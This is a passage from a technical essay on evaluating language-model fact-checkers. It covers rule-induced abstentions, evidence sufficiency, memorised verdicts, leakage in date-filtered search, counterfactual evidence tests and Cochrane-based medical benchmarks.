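| The model answered "conflicting evidence" without marking passages on both sides | Rules | 2 |
| The model wouldn't infer the verdict from a related fact | Model | 5 |
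| The model didn't resolve an unusual phrase | Model | 2 |
| The model didn't accept a satirical or fabricated origin as a refutation | Model | 4 |
| The model didn't do a calculation or make an evaluation | Model | 4 |

The rules caused ten of the 18 errors by changing a correct verdict from the model to a wrong one. In the other eight, including the Labor Day claim, the model's own verdict was also wrong. Five of these eight were contradictions of the same kind as the Labor Day claim, and the program would have labeled them correctly if it had used the model's marks on the passages instead of the model's stated verdict.

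The check on who said what was the most harmful, blocking ten verdicts, seven of them correct. For example, the program checked the claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria goes to states for a speaker, because it parsed "states" as a verb. Overall, the rules reduced correct AVeriTeC verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. On the two Wikipedia datasets, they produced a net gain of one correct verdict.

An experimenter who saw only the final verdicts would include those six AVeriTeC points in the residual disagreement and might try to fix them with a better model. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a similar problem with a simpler rule, which labeled a claim "conflicting evidence" whenever one question-and-answer pair seemed to support it and another seemed to refute it. Even with gold evidence, only 10% of those labels were right.

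Rules like these exist because readers need to see which passage a verdict rests on, so accuracy is not the only reason to keep or drop them. A builder can measure their effect with little extra work by saving the model's verdict before the program changes it.

### A stricter standard of proof

The model's own 15 abstentions fit the definition of a reasoning gap better, since the model and the annotators drew different conclusions from the same evidence. In many of these cases, the model required more proof than the annotators did. For example, a passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film. The annotators treated this as refuting a claim that it was a horror film, but the model abstained.

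A film can belong to both genres, so the abstention is defensible and may even be closer to FEVER's instructions. Thorne and colleagues told annotators that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer doesn't refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can have two citizenships. The annotators don't seem to have applied the same caution to film genres.

AVeriTeC's annotators accepted looser inferences. In four cases, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated source. The annotators labelled the claim "refuted", but the model abstained because the passages didn't discuss the event itself. Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe pointing out an untrustworthy source as an important fact-checking strategy. They also let annotators use common sense to go beyond the evidence. For example, if 33% of a group had been vaccinated by 31 January, an annotator could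 reason that the figure was unlikely to reach 50% by the next day.

*LLMpedia* (2026), which tests the factual accuracy of an encyclopedia written by a language model, deliberately sets a higher standard. Its verification prompt allows "refuted" only when the evidence explicitly contradicts the claim. If a model followed this prompt perfectly, its verdicts on the satirical stories would differ from AVeriTeC's labels. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't help, but telling the model which inferences the annotators accepted might. As with PolitiFact's burden-of-proof rule, the predictor needs a description of how the deliberators decide as well as the evidence they read.

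The reasons in the table are tentative because Anthropic's Claude proposed them after the experiment and no human independently validated them. The split of 15 abstentions by the model and 18 by the rules is more reliable because it comes directly from the saved replies.

### Claims with no evidence to find

When Pavlíček and colleagues switched from the small Wikipedia stores to the full collection, the system gave 35 fewer correct answers. The net loss was entirely on claims labelled "not enough information".

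| Correct answers | Small store | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER claims with annotated evidence (66) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER claims labelled "not enough information" (34) | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0 claims with annotated evidence (62) | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0 claims labelled "not enough information" (31) | 25 | 8 |

Search got worse, with the number of packets containing complete evidence falling from 65 to 54 on FEVER and from 62 to 55 on FEVER 2.0. But accuracy on the claims with annotated evidence hardly changed, so missing information doesn't explain the drops of 19.0 and 17.2 points in overall accuracy. If the labels are right, no passage in Wikipedia could have settled the claims on which accuracy fell.

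The small stores had made those claims too easy. For 39 of the 65, the store contained nothing about the claim's subject, and the system got 38 right. For the other 26, the store contained evidence for a related claim, and the system got 15 wrong. The full collection has pages about the subjects of these claims, so the model nearly always had something relevant to read. Of its 51 errors, 48 were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". The random stand-in sentences in the 2018 experiment also made insufficient evidence easy to recognise.

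Models sometimes give a definite verdict even when the packet is useless. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model received only items written for other claims. It still decided 43 of 300 claims, and 33 of those verdicts matched the ones it gave with sufficient evidence. It must have relied on something other than the packet, perhaps its training or the wording of the claim. A 27-billion-parameter model decided only 21 of the 300.

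Some of the 48 definite verdicts in the Wikipedia experiment may have been right, but Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check them. FEVER's annotators found only 72% of the evidence that expert annotators found without a time limit. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a competition whose organisers also added evidence that the competing systems had found. But Thorne and colleagues found only four wrong labels when they checked 227 examples themselves, so annotation errors probably don't explain most of the 48 verdicts.

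The model seems more likely to have read too much into related passages. Human ratings from the 2025 competition support this. When raters thought a system's evidence was not enough for a verdict, the system had still answered "supported" or "refuted" about 70% of the time. A builder with this problem needs a model that recognises when evidence falls short. A larger collection could make the problem worse by supplying more passages that almost settle the claim.

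### When the cited pages were available

Most of the correct answers that the system lost on AVeriTeC were on claims with definite verdicts. It got 42 of the 66 refuted claims right with the small stores but only 20 with the full collections. For supported claims, the number fell from 17 to 14 out of 21.

Missing web pages are an obvious possible cause of the drop in accuracy. The annotators cited web pages for 99 of the claims, and for 60 of these, the collection lacked at least one cited page. If missing pages were the main cause, accuracy should have fallen more on those 60 claims than on the other 39.

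| | Claims | Correct with small stores | Correct with full collections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cited page in the collection | 39 | 26 | 13 | −33 points |
| At least one cited page missing | 60 | 38 | 23 | −25 points |

Accuracy fell at least as much when every page was present as when some were missing. The samples are too small to conclude that it fell more, but there is no sign that missing pages made the drop larger.

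Poor search could still be responsible, because the system has to find a page in the collection before it can use it. The collection had every cited page for 39 claims, but the packet included all the cited pages for only six of them. A larger collection wouldn't have fixed the other 33, but better queries or ranking might have.

The form of the evidence also changed. The small stores gave the model concise answers from annotators who had studied the fact-check, while the full collections gave it passages from archived pages, and it had to work out which details mattered. Some of the annotators' answers hinted at the verdict, and losing those hints may also explain part of the 29-point drop.

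Giving the same model relevant passages selected by hand from the cited pages could separate these explanations. If accuracy returned to about 65%, poor search would be the main problem. If it stayed near 36%, much of the higher accuracy must have come from the annotators' wording. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't run this test, and they don't attribute the whole drop to retrieval.

Missing evidence doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, either. The system was right on 23 of the 60 claims for which it couldn't have found every cited page. It may have used other sources or guessed. When it was wrong on a claim with a missing page, it might still have been wrong if the page had been available.

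### Identical requests and extra searches

Pavlíček and colleagues also ran the small-store condition twice. For each of the 293 claims, the model received exactly the same request both times, but 20 verdicts changed. Seven correct answers became wrong and four wrong ones became correct. The other nine changes didn't affect whether the answer was correct.

In a second run with the full collections, 32 verdicts changed, and accuracy on FEVER 2.0 fell from 57.0% to 51.6%. The server had reused stored calculations from earlier requests, which might explain some of the variation, but the team didn't isolate the cause. Changes of this size are too small to account for overall drops of 17 to 29 points, but they can easily mislead researchers who compare two search methods.

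The team made such a comparison with two methods that allow further searches. In one, the model reads the packet and can ask for a missing fact. In the other, it writes up to three questions and searches for each. With the small stores, these methods changed whether the answer was right in 22 cases. In 21 of them, the model received the same final request as it did after a single search, so those "repairs" and "damages" were random variation.

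Extra searches brought little improvement even with the full collections, where they could have helped. Searching for each question changed the packet for about four in five claims but completed the annotated evidence for at most three more claims in each dataset. A third method let the model choose its own searches and which passages to keep. It used 8 to 11 model calls per claim but delivered complete evidence less often than a single search did. On the 714 unused claims, its accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 55.7% for a single search, a difference that could be due to chance.

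Better search might still help despite these results, because recorded evidence was available for 19 Wikipedia claims whose packets lacked it. A model with 9 billion parameters may be poor at planning searches, and the team didn't test the search methods with a larger one.

### Ten models with the same packets

To test whether other models would make similar mistakes, the team gave ten models (9 to 122 billion parameters) the same evidence packets for all 293 claims. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 85% on FEVER, 60% to 80% on FEVER 2.0 and 48% to 72% on AVeriTeC, and no model was best on all three.

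The table shows six of them. The middle columns count wrong abstentions on the 215 claims labelled "supported" or "refuted". The last column gives the change in the number of correct verdicts across all 293 claims after the program applied its rules.

| Model | Wrong abstentions | Caused or imposed by the rules | Net effect of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | +4 |
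| Qwen 3.8, 27 billion | 37 | 10 | −4 |
| Qwen 3.5, 122 billion | 28 | 8 | −3 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 50 | 7 | −6 |
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion | 75 | 21 | −15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30 billion | 82 | 3 | 0 |

The smallest model abstained least often, and for the other nine, most wrong abstentions came from the model itself. The same rules gained four correct verdicts with one model but lost 15 with Muse Glimmer, because it often answered "supported" while reporting that the evidence covered too little of the claim. The effect of a rule therefore depends on how consistently the model fills in the fields that the program checks, so a builder who changes the model should measure that effect again.

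Other models also produced the kind of contradiction seen in the Labor Day case. In 27 cases across eight of the ten models, the stated verdict was the opposite of what the model's marks on the passages implied. In 19 of those cases, the marks implied the right label.

These figures can't be added to those from the main experiment because the team used an earlier prompt, left out the check on who said what, and didn't trace whether each packet contained the complete evidence. The 9-billion-parameter model abstained fewer times, but this doesn't prove that it reasoned better, since it may have guessed more readily.

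The models tended to abstain on the same claims. For 26 of the 215 claims, at least seven of the ten models abstained, and 15 of those claims came from AVeriTeC. The packets may have lacked necessary information, or the models may share a stricter standard of proof than the annotators. People could test this by judging the 26 claims from the packets alone, as AVeriTeC's second annotators did with the original evidence. If they also answered "not enough information", the problem would be in the packets. If they reached the recorded verdicts, the problem would be in how the models read the packets.

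## Removing, replacing and hiding evidence to test the comparison

Asking people to judge the packets checks only one part of a retrieval ablation, because any of the three conditions can fail to match its name. With no evidence supplied, a model may still identify a false claim from its wording or reproduce a verdict from its training data. Retrieved evidence may include the fact-check itself, and gold evidence may include facts that nobody had recorded until a fact-checker asked. Experimenters test for these problems by changing the claim or the evidence and checking whether the model's answers change as they should.

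### Clues in the wording of a claim

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT, an early language model, to label FEVER claims from their wording alone, without any evidence. It got 61.7% of the labels right, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label. Much of this accuracy came from the annotators' habits. They often added a negation to turn a true sentence into a false claim, so 83% of the training claims containing "did not" were labelled "refuted", as were 87% of those containing "refused to". The Labor Day claim has similar wording ("incapable of honouring"), so a classifier could have labelled it correctly without the sentence about the holiday.

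Some of the facts may also have been in BERT's pretraining data. To estimate the effect, the team trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice. Its accuracy was 57.3% with word representations learned from other texts and 54.1% with random ones, so outside knowledge contributed little. The same can't safely be assumed of newer models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 81% of the AVeriTeC claims it was given without evidence.

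A classifier can also score about the same with and without evidence because it uses the evidence poorly. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with and without evidence. On FEVER, accuracy was 61.5% with the claim alone and 88.9% with evidence. On MultiFC and LIAR-PLUS, which contain real claims from fact-checking sites, the claim-only version did better than the version with evidence. But Chen, Kim and colleagues' classifier doubled its macro F1 when it received PolitiFact justifications much like those in LIAR-PLUS, so the problem may be the training more than the evidence.

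The choice of which claims to check is also a clue to the verdict. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, collected 20,274 PolitiFact ratings and found that fewer than 10% of the claims from 2021 were true or mostly true. A model that has learned this pattern can score well on a true-or-false task by labelling every claim false.

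### Verdicts the model remembers

If a model has memorised a verdict, a name in the claim probably helps it recall that verdict. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) therefore tested models on AVeriTeC claims without retrieval, first as written and then with the names hidden. Of the 2,554 claims with a name, 819 were true. With the names hidden, Qwen3-14B moved sharply towards "false" and rejected some true claims it had previously accepted with full confidence. A second recent model also moved towards "false".

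Hiding names removes information that any reader would want, so the experiment needed a control model that couldn't have seen the verdicts. It used GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. Unlike Qwen, GPT-2-XL correctly identified more of the true claims when the names were hidden. This supports the memorisation explanation, but GPT-2-XL is a weak control because it was right on only 60.6% of the original claims, while always answering "false" would have been right on 67.9%. A model of Qwen's quality with older training data would be a much better comparison.

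An easier test compares claims from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) made this comparison in several languages and warned that a claim made after the cutoff may concern an event from before it. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found many such cases when it compared fact-checking articles written by six models with the published ones. For some claims that fact-checkers first covered after the cutoff, all six models' articles were suspiciously similar to the published article. The facts needed to judge the claims had often been public for years or could be inferred from several older facts.

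The two groups of claims may also differ in difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) had this problem with GPT-4.1, which scored 74.4% on periods it might have seen in training and 72.8% on later ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.3 to 8.5 points. According to the paper, even this interval doesn't put a limit on how large the effect of memorisation could be, because the earlier and later periods differed in the number of research papers and possibly in how hard their topics were.

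An experimenter who uses a cutoff should sort claims by when the deciding facts became public, not by when the fact-check appeared. Remembering either the facts or the verdict raises a model's no-evidence score and makes the evidence look less useful, but only a remembered verdict lets the model skip the reasoning. For example, a model that knows the Massachusetts budget totals still has to choose between adjusted and unadjusted dollars before it can rate Romney's claim, unless it also remembers that PolitiFact rated the claim False.

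### Searches that return the answer

Restricting a search to pages from before the verdict can still let in later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested date filters on about 390 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. With Google's filter on, at least one page contained important later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one page revealed the answer for 41%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

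Almost all of the model's apparent skill came from these leaks. Its Brier score was 0.10 when the documents leaked strongly and 0.24 when they had no leaks, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

Some pages had changed since their publication date, some displayed links to newer stories, and others had the wrong date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize winner announced that October. It also describes a leak that remains even when every page is old. A search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022 mostly returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, while "June 18" returned ordinary pages about the date. The search engine seems to have ranked old pages by what became important later. A fixed archive of pages saved before the verdict, with a search program that uses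 no later data, would avoid both problems.

Blocking fact-checking sites doesn't work well either. Glockner and colleagues examined MultiFC, which pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with Google results. Their program found leaked evidence for 11,267 of 16,244 false claims. It identified 8,999 of these from web addresses alone and the other 2,268 only from phrases in the results, such as a Pinterest page's mention of "fake news reports" about the country singer Merle Haggard's will. Blocking fact-checking sites would have left the leaked evidence for at least those 2,268 claims in place.

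The program also missed many leaks. The team read the results for 100 claims that the program had passed as clean and found leaked evidence for 32. In a second sample of 100 claims that the program had flagged, 97 had leaked evidence. Together, these checks imply that roughly 77% of the false claims had a leak. The clean results were often of little use, since only 15 of the 100 claims in the first sample had any unleaked evidence against them.

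### Evidence without the claim

A model shouldn't be able to give a verdict from the evidence alone, because the verdict depends on the claim. The same astronomy page would refute the claim that the earth is flat and support the claim that it is round. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima, 2021) used this idea to test whether fact-checking models reason. They trained three kinds of classifier on PolitiFact claims, with the text of ten Google results as evidence, and left out either the claim or the evidence. The table gives macro F1 on the six ratings.

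| Classifier | Claim only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (word counts) | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| LSTM (an older neural network) | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| BERT | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |

BERT scored highest when its input contained the evidence but not the claim. With the claim included, it hardly used the evidence, and its score fell very little as the team deleted the search results one by one. A retrieval ablation that only compared scores for the claim alone and the claim with evidence would show that evidence added 0.01, and readers might conclude that these claims need no evidence.

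Hansen and colleagues removed PolitiFact's own pages from the search results but not other sites that repeated its verdicts, so verdicts could still leak into the evidence. Glockner and colleagues later split the same kind of data by whether their program found a leak. A BERT model that saw only the search results was right on 59% of the 2,111 claims with a detected leak and 23% of the 606 without one. Showing it the claim as well raised its accuracy on the claims without a detected leak to 26%. Leaks therefore explain most of what BERT learned from the evidence.

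Some of the rest may come from style. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022), a follow-up with the same main title, concludes that such models respond to features in the evidence that are typical of fake news, and some of its models performed worse after those features were removed.

A current language model usually rates claims without training on the dataset, so it can't learn these patterns from the labels, but it can still read a verdict in a packet. To test for this, an experimenter can hide the claim, give the model the gold packet and ask for the rating. A score well above that from always guessing the most common rating suggests a leak but doesn't prove one, because good evidence can hint at the claim. Jacobson's spending table, for example, suggests that the claim was about spending, and most of the claims PolitiFact checks are wrong.

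### Evidence that exists only because of the fact-check

Some false claims have no evidence against them until somebody checks them. Glockner and colleagues discuss the claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had a reason to publish a statement that sharks were safe. PolitiFact refuted the claim by showing that it rested on the false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil harvested from sharks.

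The team read the fact-checks of 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes and identified the main strategy in each. The method didn't apply to 25 of the claims, which involved things like doctored images.

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's own source or reasoning didn't support it | 35 |
| Found facts that contradict the claim directly | 20 |
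| Traced it to satire or another source that isn't credible | 14 |
| Reported that no trusted evidence supports it | 5 |
| Relied entirely on experts | 1 |

In 49 of the 75 cases, the evidence is useful only to someone who knows where the claim came from. For example, a tax law doesn't refute the claim that the Biden administration would spy on bank accounts unless the reader knows that the claim is a misreading of that law. If a gold packet contains the law but not the connection, the model may abstain, and the experimenter would wrongly count this as a reasoning gap. If the packet includes the fact-checker's explanation of the connection, it may reveal the verdict.

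This is why good gold evidence is hard to find. Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 datasets and found that none of the ten containing real misinformation had evidence that was both sufficient and free of leaks. LIAR-PLUS, for example, has sufficient evidence, but it comes from the fact-checkers' articles. Another dataset used passages from the sources Snopes had consulted, but annotators found that 45.5% of those passages took no position on the claim. AVeriTeC, released a year later, is better in this respect, though some of its annotators' answers may still paraphrase a conclusion.

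Glockner and colleagues count evidence as leaked if it contains information that existed only after the fact-check. This rule is sensible for a system that must judge new claims, but too strict for a gold-evidence condition. For example, PolitiFact's interviews about the payment to Iran belong in the packet even though no search could have found them beforehand. (Court judgments raise a related difficulty when the judge writes up the facts after reaching a decision.) An experimenter should count how many verdicts depended on an interview, because for those claims AG − AR includes information that better search can't recover.

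### Taking out a necessary fact

If a model uses the evidence, deleting the decisive fact should make it abstain. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) started with claims that three trained classifiers had all labelled correctly from gold evidence, then deleted a sentence or an optional phrase from that evidence, keeping the text grammatical. One claim is that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005, but according to the evidence he discovered it in 1935. Deleting "in 1935" removes the contradiction.

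Annotators then judged whether the remaining text was still enough for the original verdict. The team chose 1,000 cases for each row of the table.

| Classifiers' answers after the deletion | Cases where annotators found the evidence insufficient |
|---|---|
| All three still gave a definite verdict | 430 |
| The three disagreed | 823 |
| All three answered "not enough information" | 972 |

When all three classifiers abstained, they were nearly always right, but their unanimous verdicts didn't reliably indicate sufficient evidence. The team chose equal numbers for each row, so the count of 430 doesn't show how often a deletion misleads all three. The classifiers did best with missing dates, detecting 63% of the deletions that mattered, and worst with missing adverbs, at 21%. Removing whole sentences caused problems on HoVer, a dataset whose claims require facts from several Wikipedia articles.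 In 156 of 200 HoVer cases where a sentence was removed and all three classifiers still gave a verdict, the evidence was insufficient.

The classifiers are several generations old, and training on examples with deletions helped them considerably, raising the macro F1 of the three together from 67 to 79 at recognising insufficient evidence on one dataset. The deletion test is still useful for newer models because it needs only gold evidence and somebody to judge what remains. If a model gives the same verdict after the deletion and with no evidence, it is probably relying on memory or on the wording. If it abstains when given only the claim but not when given the remaining evidence, it is more likely to be reading too much into that evidence.

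The evidence that remains in the packet matters too. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) argues that how researchers build insufficient evidence determines what a model can learn from it. The original FEVER experiment used random sentences, which were easy to dismiss. A packet missing only the date is a harder and more realistic test.

### Changing a fact so that the verdict reverses

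A model might pass the deletion test and still rely on its memory when the evidence contradicts it. Schuster and colleagues created a test set in which the evidence can contradict what a model learned in training. One original pair consists of the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a sentence that supports it. The team wrote a second claim and a second sentence in which he is American. Combining both claims with both sentences gives four pairs, two "supported" and two "refuted". Because every claim appears once with each label, a model that uses only the claim gets exactly half right.

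The team did this for 239 pairs, producing a total of 956 pairs. BERT's accuracy dropped from 86.2% on the ordinary FEVER claims to 58.3% on the new set, and the best system from the 2018 FEVER competition dropped from 81.8% to 58.7%. The new sentences were clear to people, since two annotators agreed with 94% of the labels in a sample.

These results don't separate memory from wording, because either would make a classifier stick with its first answer. To isolate memory, an experimenter should use claims with neutral wording, like the one about Roth. Joren and colleagues report that researchers have also created such conflicts by replacing a name in a passage with a wrong one, or by having a language model write a passage supporting the wrong answer.

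For Romney's claim, the experimenter could swap the two spending totals, so that spending falls from $27.92 billion to $22.47 billion. A model that still answers False hasn't used the figures. But a current model may discount the figures because they contradict its training data, which would be sensible in ordinary use. The experimenter therefore has to state in the prompt that the packet is accurate. PolitiFact also never judged the altered numbers, so there is no slow verdict to compare with, and the test works only for changes with an obvious effect on the verdict.

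### Adding irrelevant passages to gold evidence

A retrieved packet can be worse than a gold one because it lacks evidence or because it contains distractions, and AG − AR doesn't distinguish these. One extra run does. Let AD be the agreement rate when the model receives the retrieved packet with the missing gold evidence added. Then

AG − AR = (AG − AD) + (AD − AR)

The first difference is the accuracy lost because the model has to filter out irrelevant passages, and the second is the accuracy lost because retrieval misses the evidence. In the earlier example with 200 claims, AR was 62% and AG was 78%. If AD were 71%, seven of the 16 points lost would be due to filtering and nine to missed evidence.

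The irrelevant passages should be ones that the search returned, such as a page about the right person but the wrong year, because random passages are too easy to ignore. When Atanasova and colleagues added distractions to their training examples, they chose, from the same article, the sentence that shared the most words with the claim. Adding passages also makes the packet longer, so a careful experiment would include a run with harmless text of the same length.

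### Rating whether a packet is sufficient

These tests all change the packet, whereas Joren and colleagues leave it as it is and rate whether it was sufficient. They call a packet sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even a wrong one. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the packet sufficient.

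To automate the rating, the team gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the question, the packet and one worked example, but not the correct answer. Its ratings matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult items, compared with 81% for a simple check of whether the correct answer appeared in the packet. The table shows how three models from 2024 did on a set of human-labeled questions, about 55% of which came with sufficient packets.

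| Model | Wrong, sufficient packet | Abstained, sufficient packet | Correct, insufficient packet | Wrong, insufficient packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% |

All three models were newer than those in the deletion experiments, but they still often answered when the packet didn't contain enough information. Having a packet seems to have made them more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without a packet and 52% with one, and Gemini went from 100% to 18.6%. Comparing the no-evidence and retrieved-evidence conditions therefore also compares a model that abstains more with one that abstains less.

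Luck explains only some of the correct answers the model gave with insufficient packets. Sometimes the packet supplied one fact and the model remembered another, or the question was vague and the model guessed what it meant. Luck plays a larger part when the model predicts verdicts, because there are only a few to choose from.

The definition is harder to apply to slow verdicts than to questions about where Ali lives. A packet with both the adjusted and the unadjusted Massachusetts figures supports two verdicts on Romney's claim. Under the rules of Joren and colleagues, the packet is insufficient unless it includes grounds for preferring one of them. PolitiFact's editors had enough information because they already knew how they read an unqualified claim. A rater should therefore see the deliberator's rules along with the packet. Otherwise, the rater will count differences in interpretation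 as missing information.

Pavlíček and colleagues rely on the annotated evidence instead of an automatic rater. This avoids rating errors, which Gemini made on about one in 15 of the packets it rated sufficient, but it misses packets that settle the claim with facts outside the annotated evidence. Using both methods on the same packets and examining those on which they disagree would be better than relying on either alone. Pavlíček and colleagues also note that no system in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", so the problem persisted a year later.

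### A 2026 repetition with short videos

*MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) combined several of these tests, using Claude Sonnet 4 (released in 2025) and 195 short videos, mostly in Chinese. An annotator wrote each video's main claim and labelled it "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". The evidence was divided into small units and consisted of descriptions of each video's images, a transcript and web search results.

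When the team removed the web results, macro F1 fell from 0.469 to 0.273 (95% interval for the drop, 0.11 to 0.28). The model answered "insufficient" for 153 of the 195 videos, even though it judged 134 claims to be consistent with what the video showed. Removing the images and transcript instead made no clear difference (macro F1 was 0.484). This pattern is reasonable because a video can match its claim perfectly and still come from another city or year.

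But the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Most of it comes from abstentions, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 rated AVeriTeC claims from memory. A score without outside evidence therefore depends partly on whether the model gives verdicts from memory. Published fact-checks could also have raised the score with web results by revealing the verdicts. One of the two searches for each claim added words such as "fact check" or "debunk", and the team had found some of the videos through published fact-checks. Repeating the experiment without those search words, and with fact-checks removed from the results, would show how much of the 0.196 drop came from losing other evidence.

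Irrelevant evidence did little harm. Macro F1 was 0.518 when the model received all the evidence, an average of 27.7 units. The team's own method adds units one at a time until the model rates them sufficient, and abstains if no units are left. It used 4.5 units on average and scored 0.510. With only 195 videos, the interval for this difference runs from −0.08 to 0.06, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. GPT-5.5 gave a similar result, scoring 0.586 with all the evidence and 0.559 with the team's method. The score of the older Qwen2.5-72B fell more, because it often rated a single unit sufficient.

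Claude Sonnet 4 also still gave definite verdicts too often. With all the evidence, it gave one on 75% of the videos labelled "insufficient", and the stepwise method reduced this to 61%. The method selected 97% of the units that human annotators considered necessary. This is only limited reassurance, because the annotators knew the verdict when they chose and could pick out the units that fit it.

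### Controls for a retrieval ablation

Few experiments could include every control in this table. The most useful for slow verdicts are probably the gold packet without its claim and human verdicts from the packet alone, because they test the gold-evidence score that both gaps depend on.

| Threat | Control | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim's wording gives away the verdict | Train a classifier on the claims alone | It clearly beats always giving the most common verdict |
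| The model remembers the verdict | Hide the names, and repeat with an equally good model trained on older data | Only the newer model gets much worse |
| The search finds the fact-check or later news | Search a fixed archive of pages saved before the verdict | Accuracy is much lower than with open search |
| The gold packet gives away the verdict | Show the packet without the claim | The model still predicts the verdict well |
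| The gold packet is insufficient | Ask people to judge the claim from the packet alone | They abstain or reach a different verdict |
| The model fills in missing facts | Delete the decisive fact | It gives the same verdict although people find the evidence insufficient |
| The model prefers its memory or the wording to the evidence | Change the decisive fact so that the verdict should reverse | The verdict stays the same |
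| Irrelevant passages mislead the model | Add the missing gold evidence to the retrieved packet | Accuracy stays well below the score with gold evidence alone |

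## Medical and legal verdicts with documents on record

Medical reviewers list the studies they used, hospitals keep the test results behind a diagnosis, and courts publish reasons for their decisions. An experimenter can build a gold packet from these records with less guesswork than from fact-checks, because fact-checkers seldom record everything they consulted. But every record leaves something out, and a model may disagree with the verdict because of what is missing.

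### Systematic reviews and the studies behind them

A systematic review, which draws conclusions from the existing studies on a medical question, takes 67 weeks on average. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave language models the studies behind published reviews and asked for the reviewers' conclusions. The reviews came from Cochrane, a non-profit organisation, and follow a standard format. Each review lists its studies and gives the weight of each in the analysis.

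The resulting benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews. Each asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same when patients get one treatment instead of another. The model can also answer "uncertain effect", when the reviewers did an analysis but couldn't reach a conclusion, or "insufficient data", when the studies didn't allow an analysis.

The model receives the studies but not the review. The team had the full text of 114 of the 329 articles and used abstracts for the rest. To check that this material was sufficient, annotators kept a question only if studies making up at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis gave figures for both groups and for the difference between them.

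The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions (95% interval, 56.4 to 68.5), and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Accuracy rose considerably between 7 and 70 billion parameters and then levelled off. DeepSeek V3 beat DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, but a Llama model trained on R1's output beat the ordinary version. Extra training on medical texts never helped and usually lowered accuracy.

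Some errors were formatting failures unrelated to medicine. Eight models gave a valid answer to fewer than 60% of the questions, and one gave no valid answers. On average, only 58% of the valid answers were correct, so formatting explains just part of the disagreement.

**Weak evidence.** Cochrane reviewers often rate the certainty of a conclusion on a scale from very low to high. The models agreed with the reviewers more often when the rating was higher. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack the experts' scepticism towards weak studies. This is plausible, but a second team of reviewers might also agree with the first less often when the evidence is weak, and the study includes no estimate of how often two teams would agree.

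A packet may also show which treatment did better without including enough to judge how far to trust the finding. The annotators checked for results, and an abstract can report a result without mentioning that many participants dropped out. DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 4.8% higher with full text than with abstracts alone, but HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, a medical model that handles long inputs poorly, did 24.8% better with only the abstracts.

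Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every study individually supported the reviewers' answer, and on 41% when none did. However, a study counted as supporting the answer if DeepSeek V3 itself reached the reviewers' conclusion from that study alone. The 92% partly reflects questions that this model finds easy, so it is weak evidence about how the model handles conflicting studies. Conflict between studies can't be the only difficulty, because no model reached 60% on questions with a single study.

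Every model that gave any valid answers got the same 53 questions wrong. One of these questions compares daily COVID-19 testing with ten days of isolation for people exposed at school. The reviewers answered "uncertain effect" because test results for staff were missing at many schools and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". It had the full article but didn't mention the missing results, and it relied on figures for symptomatic infections when the question was about all infections. This is a reasoning gap because the packet contained the reasons for the reviewers' doubts.

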